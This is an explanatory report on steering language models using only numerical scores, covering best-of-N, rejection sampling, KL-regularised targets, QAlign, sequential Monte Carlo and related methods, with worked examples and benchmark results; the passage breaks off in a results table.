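# Steering language models by scores alone: alignment with zeroth-order feedback

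## What does it mean to steer a language model by scores alone?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole output. For a fixed prompt, a language model is therefore a probability distribution over complete outputs, most of them very unlikely. Steering the model means changing that distribution, or selecting among outputs drawn from it, so that the outputs somebody wants turn up more often.

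Steering a language model by scores alone means guiding it with only a numerical score for each finished output. The score may be a program's running time, the number of unit tests it fails, or a rating from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. If lower scores are better, the score is a cost, written d(s) for an output s, and changing its sign turns it into a reward, for which higher is better.

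Optimisation theory calls the source of such numbers an oracle, meaning a black box that takes a point and returns some information about it. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg, 2026) classifies oracles by what they return. A zeroth-order oracle returns the value of a function at the point, a first-order oracle its gradient, and a second-order oracle its Hessian, the table of second derivatives. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which the value changes along each coordinate, and zeroth-order feedback doesn't include this information. If an essay comes back with only a score of 3, its author has to guess whether the opening or the argument was at fault. The value can also be noisy, just as timing the same program twice gives two slightly different numbers.

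In a continuous space, a function's values are enough to approximate its gradient. The difference between the values at two neighbouring points, divided by the distance between the points, approximates the slope. Berahas and colleagues analyse many versions of this method. It fails on text because there is no sentence a thousandth of the way from one sentence to another. But a model's weights are real numbers, so evolution strategies (ES) can try random perturbations of the weights and average the perturbations, weighted by their scores. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes ES as a zeroth-order method that approximates a gradient.

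### Three meanings of "without gradients"

The phrase "gradient-free" can refer to any of these conditions:

- No gradient of the cost. The scorer returns a number and nothing else, so it can be a compiler, a stopwatch or a person.
- No backpropagation through the model. Backpropagation is the usual way to compute how a loss changes with every weight of a network. It works backwards through the layers and takes a good deal of memory.
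- No change of weights. The model stays as it was, and only the prompt, the sampling or the choice among samples differs.

Steering by scores alone requires only that a method work without a gradient of the cost. Best-of-N, which draws N outputs, scores them and keeps the best, happens to meet all three conditions. Retraining on elite samples, the lowest-cost outputs of each round, needs only values from the oracle, but the retraining is ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights and usually relies on backpropagation. Evolution strategies change the weights without backpropagation. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied them to models with billions of weights, running each perturbed model forwards and recording one reward per response.

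GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the case most likely to confuse readers. The model produces a group of outputs for the same question, and the group's average reward is the baseline. Training makes outputs above the baseline more likely and outputs below it less likely. The calculation also scales by the spread of rewards within the group, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

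The rewards in GRPO are plain numbers, yet the method computes gradients at every step. A line of algebra explains how. Write π(s) for the probability that the model produces s, and R(s) for the reward. The mean reward is the sum of π(s)R(s) over all outputs. Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient of the mean reward is

Σ π(s) · R(s) · ∇ log π(s).

The reward only multiplies the gradient of a log-probability, so it never has to be differentiated. Sampling outputs from the model estimates the sum, and backpropagation computes ∇ log π(s). GRPO builds on this formula, so it counts as steering by scores alone even though it backpropagates through the model and changes its weights.

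*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents the opposite combination, a method called SEA that leaves every weight unchanged but needs the gradient of the reward. SEA starts from an output of the base model, the language model before any steering, and represents it by the model's raw numerical scores over the vocabulary instead of definite words. It then repeatedly moves those numbers in the direction that raises both the reward and the base model's probability, adding some random noise at each step. The reward model must therefore accept input that is not yet definite words and allow backpropagation through itself. Neither a stopwatch nor a human rater meets these requirements, so SEA is outside the scope of this report.

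### What access each method needs

Restrictions on the scorer limit steering in practice, and so does how much of the language model the person steering it can access. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) points out that many leading models are available only as black-box services, which accept text and return text.

The usual terms for levels of access to a model come from auditing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access (submit queries, observe outputs), grey-box access (some internals, such as log-probabilities or activations) and white-box access (everything, including gradients and the ability to fine-tune). They follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which took the scheme from software testing. Four levels work better for steering,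 because the grey-box category is too broad when a service may well return probabilities but keep its activations private.

Best-of-N and methods that write earlier outputs and their scores into the prompt need only samples from the model. According to Pan, Li and colleagues' *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), methods that act on the prompt before generation suit closed models well, while methods that intervene during generation often need access to the model's internals.

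Output probabilities are the next level of access. Some forms of guided sampling need them because they accept or reject an output according to how likely the model was to produce it. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that some services return log-probabilities for only the top-ranked tokens, with cutoffs that vary by provider, so the probability of a needed token may be missing. Terminology is loose here too. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes access to samples, their probabilities and their rewards, and calls this black-box access, although auditors would call it grey-box.

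MISVO, a method from *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), steers a model by changing its internal activations. At each position in the text, it adds a vector to the model's last hidden state, just before the output layer turns that state into token probabilities. It adjusts the vectors by sampling responses and weighting them by reward, much as in the formula above. Because the vectors enter so late, the calculation involves only the output layer and doesn't require backpropagation through the rest of the network. All weights stay fixed, and the reward can come from a black box. But the user must be able to read and alter hidden states, which a text-only service does not permit.

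Changing a model's weights requires either access to them or a service that fine-tunes the model for the user. ES has to add noise to the weights and run the resulting model, and GRPO has to backpropagate. Retraining on elite samples requires less access, since a service that accepts training texts and hosts the resulting model is enough.

| Method | Gradient of the cost | Backpropagation through the model | Weights change | Access to the model |
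|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No | No | No | Samples |
| Scores in the prompt | No | No | No | Samples |
| Guided sampling with an accept-or-reject step | No | No | No | Samples and output probabilities |
| MISVO | No | Output layer only | No | Hidden states and output layer |
| Retraining on elite samples | No | Usually | Yes | Samples and fine-tuning |
| ES | No | No | Yes | Weights |
| GRPO | No | Yes | Yes | Weights and backpropagation |
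| SEA (outside the subject) | Yes | Yes | No | Internals of the model and of the scorer |

The term "inference-time" doesn't reliably show where a method falls in any of these columns. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) uses it in the strict sense, to mean selecting or steering responses without updating the model's parameters. Others use it for anything that happens after a particular problem arrives, including retraining. *Sample-Efficient Optimization over Generative Priors via Coarse Learnability* (Awasthi, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each problem instance and gives inference-time alignment as its motivation.

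*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) goes further in the same direction by running reinforcement learning on a single problem, such as making one piece of graphics-processor code run faster. The reward for that task is the inverse of the running time. A run takes 50 training steps with 512 sampled attempts each and costs about $500. The aim is a single excellent solution, so the retrained model does not need to be good for anything else. Yuksekgonul and colleagues contrast their method with systems like AlphaEvolve, which keep the model's weights frozen and use past attempts only to shape the next prompt.

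### The target distribution

Nearly all of these methods can be compared against the same ideal. Let L(s) be the probability of output s under the base model. The target distribution reweights it toward low cost:

p(s) ∝ L(s) · exp(−T · d(s)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each output by the total over all outputs gives probabilities that sum to one. T is the tilt strength. At T = 0 the target is the base model, and as T grows the target concentrates on the lowest-cost outputs the base model can produce. Awasthi and colleagues call T a temperature, although it behaves as an inverse temperature.

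A prompt with only three possible outputs shows the effect. The base model strongly favours A, which has the highest cost.

| | Cost | Base model | Target at T = 2 | Target at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 2 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.004 |
| Output B | 1 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.057 |
| Output C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.939 |
| Mean cost | | 1.89 | 1.17 | 0.06 |

For T = 2, the three weights are 0.90 · e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0165, 0.09 · e⁻² ≈ 0.0122 and 0.01 · e⁰ = 0.0100. Dividing each by their total, about 0.0387, gives the column in the table, which sums to 1.01 because of rounding. Output A is still the most likely of the three, even though it is the worst. The tilt multiplies the odds of C against A by e⁴, about 55, which is not quite enough to overcome starting odds of 1 to 90. At T = 5, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and C becomes by far the most likely output.

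Two outputs with equal cost keep exactly the relative odds they had under the base model. Awasthi and colleagues use this to divide the work between an ordinary algorithm and the language model. In their example of a scenic route, the algorithm checks that the roads connect, and the result becomes the cost. The language model supplies the sense of what counts as scenic, which no simple algorithm can compute. Minimising the cost alone would ignore scenery and return any connected route.

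How far has the target moved from the base model? The usual measure is the KL divergence. For a distribution q it is

KL(q‖L) = Σ q(s) · ln(q(s)/L(s)),

the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over outputs drawn from q. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. The value is zero when the distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric, so the order matters. In the example, the target lies 0.92 nats from the base model at T = 2 and 4.22 nats at T = 5.

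KL divergence also explains why the exponential appears in the formula. Suppose somebody wants a low average cost but has to pay for moving away from the base model, at a price of 1/T per nat. The quantity to minimise over all distributions q is

(mean cost under q) + (1/T) · KL(q‖L).

Substituting the definition of p turns this into (1/T) · KL(q‖p) plus a constant that does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions match, so the best q is p itself. At T = 2, leaving the base model alone scores 1.89, always answering C scores 2.30, and the target scores 1.63. Entesari and colleagues start from the same trade-off, stated in terms of rewards, and note that their method can generally only approximate its solution because adding a vector at each position cannot produce every distribution over outputs. Similar limits apply to any method that must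 express the target through a particular network.

Knowing the target's formula does not make the target easy to sample from. The relevant quantity is coverage, the ratio p(s)/L(s) of an output's probability under the target to its probability under the sampling model. The ratio is large when an output is common under the target but rare under the model. For output C, it is about 26 at T = 2 and about 94 at T = 5. Huang and colleagues average the ratio over outputs drawn from the target distribution, which gives 8 and 88 for these two targets. In training, Yuksekgonul and colleagues weight each sampled attempt by exp(βR) divided by its average, where β corresponds to T. This weight is exactly the coverage ratio between the tilted distribution and the current model.

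With three outputs, poor coverage is a minor problem. C comes up about once in a hundred draws, and a hundred draws take little compute. But if getting a good output depends on twenty independent choices, and the base model gets each one right half the time, a good output comes up about once in a million draws. Each further choice doubles the expected number of draws. Awasthi and colleagues study this case, in which the target lies exponentially far from the base model and drawing from the base model directly is no longer feasible.

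## How far can drawing many answers and keeping the best one go?

The simplest way to use a score is to draw several outputs and keep the one that scores best. How well this works depends mostly on how often the base model produces a good output. We assume for now that the output with the best score really is the best one.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N keeps the cheapest of N independent draws from the base model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution of the returned output when no two outputs have the same cost. Let F(s) be the probability that a single draw costs at least as much as s, and F⁻(s) the probability that it costs strictly more. Best-of-N returns s when all N draws cost at least as much as s but not all of them cost more, which has probability

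F(s)^N − F⁻(s)^N.

In the earlier example, the base model produces A (cost 2) 90% of the time, B (cost 1) 9% of the time and C (cost 0) 1% of the time. For B, F is 0.99 and F⁻ is 0.90, so best-of-10 returns B with probability 0.99¹⁰ − 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 0.56.

| N | Output A | Output B | Output C | Mean cost | KL from base model | ln N − (N−1)/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 0 | 0 |
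| 10 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 3.14 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | ~0 | 0.00004 | 0.99996 | 0.00004 | 4.60 | 5.91 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula in the last column is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model. Many papers have used it as if it were exact.

The formula comes from an idealised case in which every single output has negligible probability. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of base-model outputs that it beats. For an ordinary draw, u is uniform. For the best of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1), and the mean of ln u under that density is −1/N. The KL divergence is the mean of the log of the density:

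ln N + (N−1)·(−1/N) = ln N − (N−1)/N.

Real models often produce the same output more than once, and further draws change nothing once the best output has turned up. In the example, the KL divergence can never exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.61, which it reaches when best-of-N always returns C, but the formula keeps growing with N. With two equally likely outputs, the maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. As a rule of thumb, Beirami and colleagues multiply N by the base model's probability of the returned output. The formula is accurate when this product is far below one, but its error can grow without limit when the product is far above one. They found the formula loose even at N ≈ 20 when they gave a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model prompts with few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?". Researchers who relied on the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-N moves from the base model.

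Best-of-N generally doesn't sample from the target distribution, because it uses only the order of the costs, while the target also depends on their size. However, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) identifies continuous cases in which the two distributions match exactly. For example, if the reward is ln u, tilting by it with strength N−1 multiplies the density by u^(N−1), just as best-of-N does.

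When they differ, the target is better, since it has the lowest mean cost possible at its distance from the base model. In the example, best-of-10 has a mean cost of 1.25, and the target at the same distance has 1.18. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for the most that steering can gain. The fall in mean cost from the base model L to the target p is

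(1/T) · (KL(p‖L) + KL(L‖p)).

At T = 2, the two divergences are 0.92 and 0.53 nats. Half their sum is 0.72, which matches the drop from 1.89 to 1.17. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to estimate this limit from base-model samples alone, before any training.

They then measured how close real methods come to the limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-N was on or near the limit for every N up to 10,000. GRPO, the related reinforcement learning method PPO, and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, all fell well below it. So best-of-N gets nearly as much reward as possible for each nat of KL divergence. But at the far end of the curve, it had to generate and score almost 10,000 answers for each query, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues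 call impractical for deployment.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling keeps drawing until it accepts an output, so the number of draws varies. To sample exactly from the target distribution, accept each output s with probability

exp(−T · (d(s) − d_min)),

where d_min is the lowest possible cost. The base model produces s with probability L(s), and s then survives with this probability, so accepted outputs follow L(s) · exp(−T · d(s)) after normalisation. The procedure never needs to know L(s) itself. In the example, 3.9% of draws survive at T = 2 and 1.1% at T = 5, so one accepted output takes about 26 draws in the first case and 94 in the second.

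A simpler version, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, accepts the first output whose cost is at or below a threshold. Outputs that pass keep their relative odds under the base model, and all others are excluded. If a single draw passes with probability w, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average, and the KL divergence of its output distribution from the base model is ln(1/w) nats.

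Setting the threshold at cost 1 in the example gives w = 0.10. The procedure then takes ten draws on average and returns B nine times out of ten and C otherwise. The mean cost is 0.90, lower than the 1.25 of best-of-10. But the result is 2.30 nats from the base model, and the target at that distance has a mean cost of 0.60. Beirami and colleagues find the same pattern in general, with best-of-N gaining more per nat of KL divergence and the threshold rule gaining more for a given amount of computation. The better choice depends on whether the user cares more about limiting changes to the model's behaviour or limiting computation.

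### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N also draws N outputs and scores them, but picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−T · d). With N = 1, this is the base model. It approaches ordinary best-of-N as T grows for a fixed N, and the target distribution as N grows for a fixed T.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds how quickly it gets there. In terms of the average coverage ratio C, the KL divergence between the target and what the procedure actually samples is at most

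ln(1 + (C − 1)/N).

The average coverage ratio in the example was 8 for the milder target (T = 2) and 88 for the stronger one (T = 5). To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 nats, soft best-of-N therefore needs about 67 draws at T = 2 and 830 at T = 5.

If the score is correct, no rule for choosing among N outputs already drawn can beat picking the one with the best score. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, likewise prefer ordinary best-of-N when the score has no error. The soft version, with its random choice, suits users who want to control how far they move from the base model, because T can vary smoothly while N changes in whole steps. It is also useful when the score is faulty.

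### The price of a rare answer

The chance that C appears at least once in N draws is 1 − 0.99^N. That is about 10% for N = 10 and 63% for N = 100, and reaching 99% takes 459 draws. An answer with small probability q has a 63% chance of appearing in about 1/q draws and a 99% chance in about 4.6/q draws.

This is practical when q is one in a hundred, but not when q shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer, as in the earlier case of twenty independent choices. Even if each step is right with probability 0.9, a 200-step solution is entirely correct only about once in 1.4 billion draws.

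No rule for choosing among N draws, however clever, can raise an output's probability by more than a factor of N, because an output has to appear before it can be selected, and the chance that it appears is at most N times its probability under the base model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove a matching result for methods that can only sample and score. They compare such methods with a better model that makes no output more than M times as likely as the base model does. In the worst case, coming close to that model's performance takes M draws, up to logarithmic factors, even with a correct score.

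Much of the practical success of best-of-N comes from a less demanding goal, which is to beat one fresh draw from the base model. Its win rate is the probability of doing so, with ties counting half. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate is at most N/(N+1). Among N+1 draws without ties, each is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-N chooses from N of them. Ten draws can therefore win up to 91% of comparisons. Ties reduce this to 78% in the three-output example, where ten draws have only a 10% chance of including C.

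Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. They argue that win rate is the more natural measure for dialogue or creative writing, where people can say which of two answers they prefer but the numerical reward has little meaning of its own. A few draws may satisfy someone who wants a better summary, but that doesn't help someone who needs the one correct proof.

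### Selecting whole outputs or single pieces

When good whole answers are too rare, one alternative is to select while the answer is still being written. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares the two approaches in a simplified setting, where a sequence has m independent symbols, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the sequence's reward is the average of these. Blockwise selection draws several whole sequences and chooses one, while symbolwise selection draws several candidates for each symbol and chooses one before moving to the next.

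Nearly all long sequences have an average score close to the mean, so choosing among them gains little. With blockwise selection, which picks among whole sequences, the number of samples needed to raise the average by ε grows exponentially in m·ε², where m is the sequence length. For 1,000 symbols that are each good half the time, raising the share of good symbols from 50% to 60% requires at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, sequences. Symbolwise selection, which picks each symbol separately, reaches 75% with two candidates per symbol, because a symbol is bad only if both candidates are. Matching a fixed target distribution with soft best-of-N requires the same exponential growth in samples.

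Choosing symbol by symbol needs fewer samples but more scoring. Two candidates for each of 1,000 symbols require 2,000 scorings, compared with two for a pair of whole sequences. This can be impractical if the scorer is a large reward model, and it is impossible for some objectives, such as a program's running time, which can't be measured until the program is complete. In real text, symbols also depend on each other and the total reward is rarely a simple sum over them, so the size of the advantage in this setting is a poor guide to its size in practice.

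Choosing among blocks of several tokens is a compromise. Beirami and colleagues cite earlier work in which this method generally reached similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with an N ten times smaller.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that a verifier for partial outputs can reduce the number of calls to the generator, but warns that rejecting one token at a time may change how often each valid output appears. Suppose answers start with X or Y equally often, and half of the continuations after X are valid, while all of those after Y are. If only complete answers are checked, a third of the valid ones start with X. A token-by-token check accepts both openings, since either can lead to a valid answer, and redraws only the continuation, so half of the answers start with X. This doesn't matter to a user who wants any valid answer,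 but the outputs no longer follow the base model's distribution restricted to valid answers.

### Adding a limit on harm

Users often care about two scores at once, such as helpfulness and harmfulness. They can combine them into one number, but then they have to guess how much helpfulness to give up for a unit less harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate this exchange rate from a limit that the user sets on average harm. Their method, LARA, ranks outputs by

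r − λ·c,

where r is the helpfulness reward, c the harm cost and λ a single multiplier. Suppose one answer has helpfulness 3 and harm 2, and another has helpfulness 2 and harm −1. At λ = 0 the first wins. At λ = 0.6 the first scores 1.8 and the second 2.6, so the second wins.

To find λ, LARA takes several base-model responses to each prompt in a set and reweights them by the exponential of the combined score, as in the target distribution. The average harm after reweighting never increases as λ rises, so a binary search can find the smallest λ that meets the limit without generating new responses for each value it tries. Best-of-N then uses the combined score in place of the reward.

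Chittepu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, two models of about 3 billion parameters, after fine-tuning both to follow instructions. For calibration they used 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with 20 responses per prompt. They recomputed λ on 10,000 random resamplings of this set and took the 97.5th percentile as a cautious choice, which took about two minutes. With harm limits of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, the multipliers came out at about 0.6 and 2.0. Best-of-N then used N = 20. The results for a range of limits on Llama were:

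| Limit on average harm | Multiplier λ | Average harm with best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

At −3.00 the limit has no effect, because selecting for helpfulness alone already meets it. Near −4.50, λ has to rise sharply for a small further reduction in harm. No value of λ achieves −5.00, because best-of-20 can only return an answer that the base model wrote.

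Separate reward and cost models scored the Llama outputs on 1,024 test prompts. LARA with best-of-N had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the model's weights. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and competitive with it on harmlessness. Safe-RLHF, which trains the model with reinforcement learning under the same kind of limit, did best overall.

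When GPT-4o-mini rated the outputs instead, the value of λ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, which had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. That is plausible, but it is still somewhat unclear how large the safety gain would look under scorers outside this family. The limit applies only to the average over prompts and responses, so a single response can still be very harmful.

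### Training a model for the selection it will undergo

Best-of-N can also be used after training, but a model that gives the best single answers doesn't necessarily give the best set of four to choose from. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a model for the selection its outputs will later go through. It replaces each raw reward with the share of base-model responses to the same prompt that the output beats, estimated from 100 samples. For best-of-4, it then transforms this share u into e^(10u). Moving from the 90th to the 100th percentile then counts about 55 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th, so training favours occasional excellent answers over reliably decent ones.

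InfAlign's last step is ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO and a KL-divergence penalty. Like GRPO, PPO backpropagates through the model, so InfAlign is not gradient-free.

In tests with Google's PaLM-2 S model at N = 4, this raised the best-of-N win rate against the base model by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation, compared with the best competing training method. The same approach applies when an attacker keeps asking until the model produces something harmful. In that case the worst of the N answers matters, and a transformation that emphasises the low end raised the worst-of-N win rate by up to 5%.

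## Can a search that builds on earlier samples do better?

Best-of-N draws each sample independently of the earlier ones. A search that changes part of an earlier output can need far fewer samples, provided that the score improves as an output gets closer to being right.

In the earlier case of twenty independent choices, each right half the time, about one draw in a million is fully correct. A search can instead start with an output that has ten wrong choices, redraw one randomly chosen position at a time, and undo any change that raises the cost. If the cost is the number of wrong choices, a step with k choices still wrong fixes one of them with probability k/40, so fixing them all takes 40 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 117 steps on average. If the cost is 0 for a fully correct output and 1 for everything else, all wrong outputs have the same cost, so nothing guides the search and it takes a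 million steps or more.

### Metropolis–Hastings

A search that undoes every bad change ends up at a low-cost output no matter how strange that output is under the base model. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm sometimes moves to a worse output, at a rate that makes the outputs it visits follow the target distribution in the long run. It repeats these steps:

1. From the current output s, propose another output s′. Write q(s′|s) for the probability of proposing s′ from s.
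2. Compute the ratio p(s′) · q(s|s′) / (p(s) · q(s′|s)).
3. If the ratio is at least 1, move to s′. Otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio, and stay at s if the move fails.

The algorithm works even when the target's normalising constant is unknown, because the constant cancels in the ratio (Zhu and Lu, 2026, *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*).

The simplest proposal is a fresh draw from the base model, so that q(s′|s) is just L(s′). The base-model probabilities then cancel too, and the acceptance probability is

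min(1, exp(−T · (d(s′) − d(s)))).

In the three-output example at T = 2, the chain accepts a proposed move from B (cost 1) to A (cost 2) with probability e⁻², or 13.5%. It accepts 1.8% of proposed moves from C (cost 0) to A and every proposed move to a lower cost. These acceptance rates keep the target distribution in balance. The chain spends 43% of its time at A and proposes C in 1% of those steps, so 0.43% of all steps go from A to C. It spends 26% of its time at C, proposes A in 90% of those steps and accepts 1.8% of these proposals, so 0.43% of all steps also go from C to A.

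Starting from one base-model draw, the chain has a 9% chance of being at C after 10 steps, 22% after 50 and 25% after 100. But it finds C no sooner than best-of-N does, because each proposal is still a base-model draw with a 1% chance of being C. A strong tilt also wastes most proposals. Once the chain has settled, it accepts 51% of them at T = 2 and only 2% at T = 5.

### QAlign

To benefit from earlier samples, the proposal has to keep some of the current output. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, do this with a method called QAlign. It picks a position in the current answer uniformly at random, keeps everything before that position and has the base model write a new ending. With R for the reward and |s| for the length of an answer in tokens, it accepts the new answer with probability

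min(1, exp(T · (R(s′) − R(s))) · |s| / |s′|).

Suppose T = 2, the current answer has 200 tokens and a reward of 1, and the new one has 250 tokens and a reward of 0.5. The acceptance probability is then e⁻¹ · 0.8 ≈ 0.29.

The base-model probabilities also cancel out of this rule. The two answers share a beginning, so their probabilities under the base model differ only in the endings, and the proposal draws each ending with its base-model probability. Only the choice of position still affects the rule, because the chance of picking a given position is 1/|s| from the old answer and 1/|s′| from the new one. QAlign therefore doesn't need the output probabilities that other accept-or-reject methods require. It can use a service that returns only text, as long as the user can supply the start of an answer for the model to continue.

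The chain converges to the target distribution for the given prompt. Faria and Smith then choose the most common final answer among its samples. For open-ended tasks, they choose the response whose wording overlaps most with the others.

Their main test used Tülu 3 8B, an open model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a reward model from the same family. They set T = 2, which made the chain accept about half of its proposals on a small set of training problems. The baselines were best-of-N, a majority vote over independent samples, and a weighted vote in which each sample counts in proportion to the exponential of its reward. They also took a majority vote over samples from a version of the model that DPO had trained on 271,000 preference pairs. With 1,024 samples per question, the scores in percent were:

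| Test | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO and majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
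| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Voting probably explains most of QAlign's lead over best-of-N, since a plain majority vote, which ignores the reward, already beats best-of-N by 8.8 points. The weighted vote is the closest comparison for the search itself, because it approximates the same target distribution from independent draws. QAlign beats it by 0.3 to 5.4 points on the four tests with definite answers. QAlign clearly beats the DPO model on TruthfulQA and MATH500 but loses by less than a point on the other three tests, so the two are closer than the averages suggest.

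In a second test, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained for mathematics, Faria and Smith drew up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, best-of-N beat QAlign at first but got worse with more samples because of errors in the reward model, while QAlign kept improving. On GSM-Symbolic, which takes the same kind of problem, changes the numbers and adds irrelevant clauses, the reward model was less reliable, and QAlign needed a lot of computation just to match a majority vote.

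QAlign rewrites half of an answer on average at each step, so a given number of steps generates about half as many tokens as the same number of independent samples. But the steps must run one after another, while best-of-N can draw all its samples in parallel.

Rewriting the ending also makes early mistakes hard to repair. In the twenty-choice problem, if only the last choice is wrong, QAlign picks that position and redraws it correctly once in 40 steps on average. If only the first choice is wrong, QAlign has to redraw all twenty to fix it, and the new output will typically have ten wrong instead of one.

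### Selecting unfinished text

Sequential Monte Carlo selects among outputs while the model is still writing them. It keeps a population of unfinished outputs, known as particles, and repeats three steps:

1. Extend every particle by a token, a sentence or a longer block.
2. Score the particles, and weight each one by how much its score has risen.
3. Resample, which means drawing a new population of the same size from the old one, with replacement and in proportion to the weights.

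If four particles have weights 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first has 2.4 copies in the next population on average, and each of the last two disappears about two thirds of the time.

When the scorer can detect a wrong choice immediately, 16 particles are enough to solve the twenty-choice problem. About half of them get each choice right, and resampling discards the others. The search fails only if all 16 get the same choice wrong, which has a 1 in 65,536 chance of happening at each position. It therefore succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, using 16 outputs instead of a million.

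In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to mathematics, using a process reward model (a network trained to rate the individual steps of a solution). Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct (1.5 billion parameters) surpassed GPT-4o with four particles, and the 7-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's o1 with 32. The method needed between a quarter and a sixteenth of the computation of searches that always keep the highest-scoring steps. Generation takes about as much computation as writing N complete answers, if the system stores the computation for beginnings that several particles share.

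But most scorers are meant for finished text, and a half-written proof, for example, may still turn out valid or invalid. Zhu and Lu explain that the ideal score for a beginning is the average of exp(−T · d) over all the ways the base model might finish it. In the earlier example, half of the continuations after X are valid and all the continuations after Y are, so the ideal scores are 0.5 and 1. Selecting by these scores gives X its correct share of one third, but computing them exactly requires considering every possible continuation.

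An approximate score can be enough if its errors are small. Zhu and Lu measure the error by comparing the score of a beginning with its average score one step later. With ideal scores the two are equal. If they can differ by a factor of up to 1 + ε and the text has n steps, then in the worst case any method that can only extend beginnings and score them needs a number of operations that grows at least as fast as

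(1 + ε)^(2n/3).

For 300 steps, this factor is about 190 million with an error of 10% and about 2 with an error of 1/300. Zhu and Lu prove that with an error that small, sequential Monte Carlo takes only polynomial time in the number of steps. A scorer for long texts therefore has to be much more accurate at each step than one for short texts. This is a worst-case result, but real problems can be easier.

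One way to improve a partial score is to write a few trial continuations and see how they turn out. Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, combine this lookahead with Metropolis–Hastings. They run sequential Monte Carlo with 16 particles, in blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics. Resampling produces duplicates, and for each duplicate with a low score, the algorithm proposes a different last block. It writes two trial continuations for each version and uses their scores to decide whether to accept the change. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and on MATH500. The percentages of problems solved were:

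| Model and test | Single sample | Sequential Monte Carlo | With lookahead | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 56.1 |
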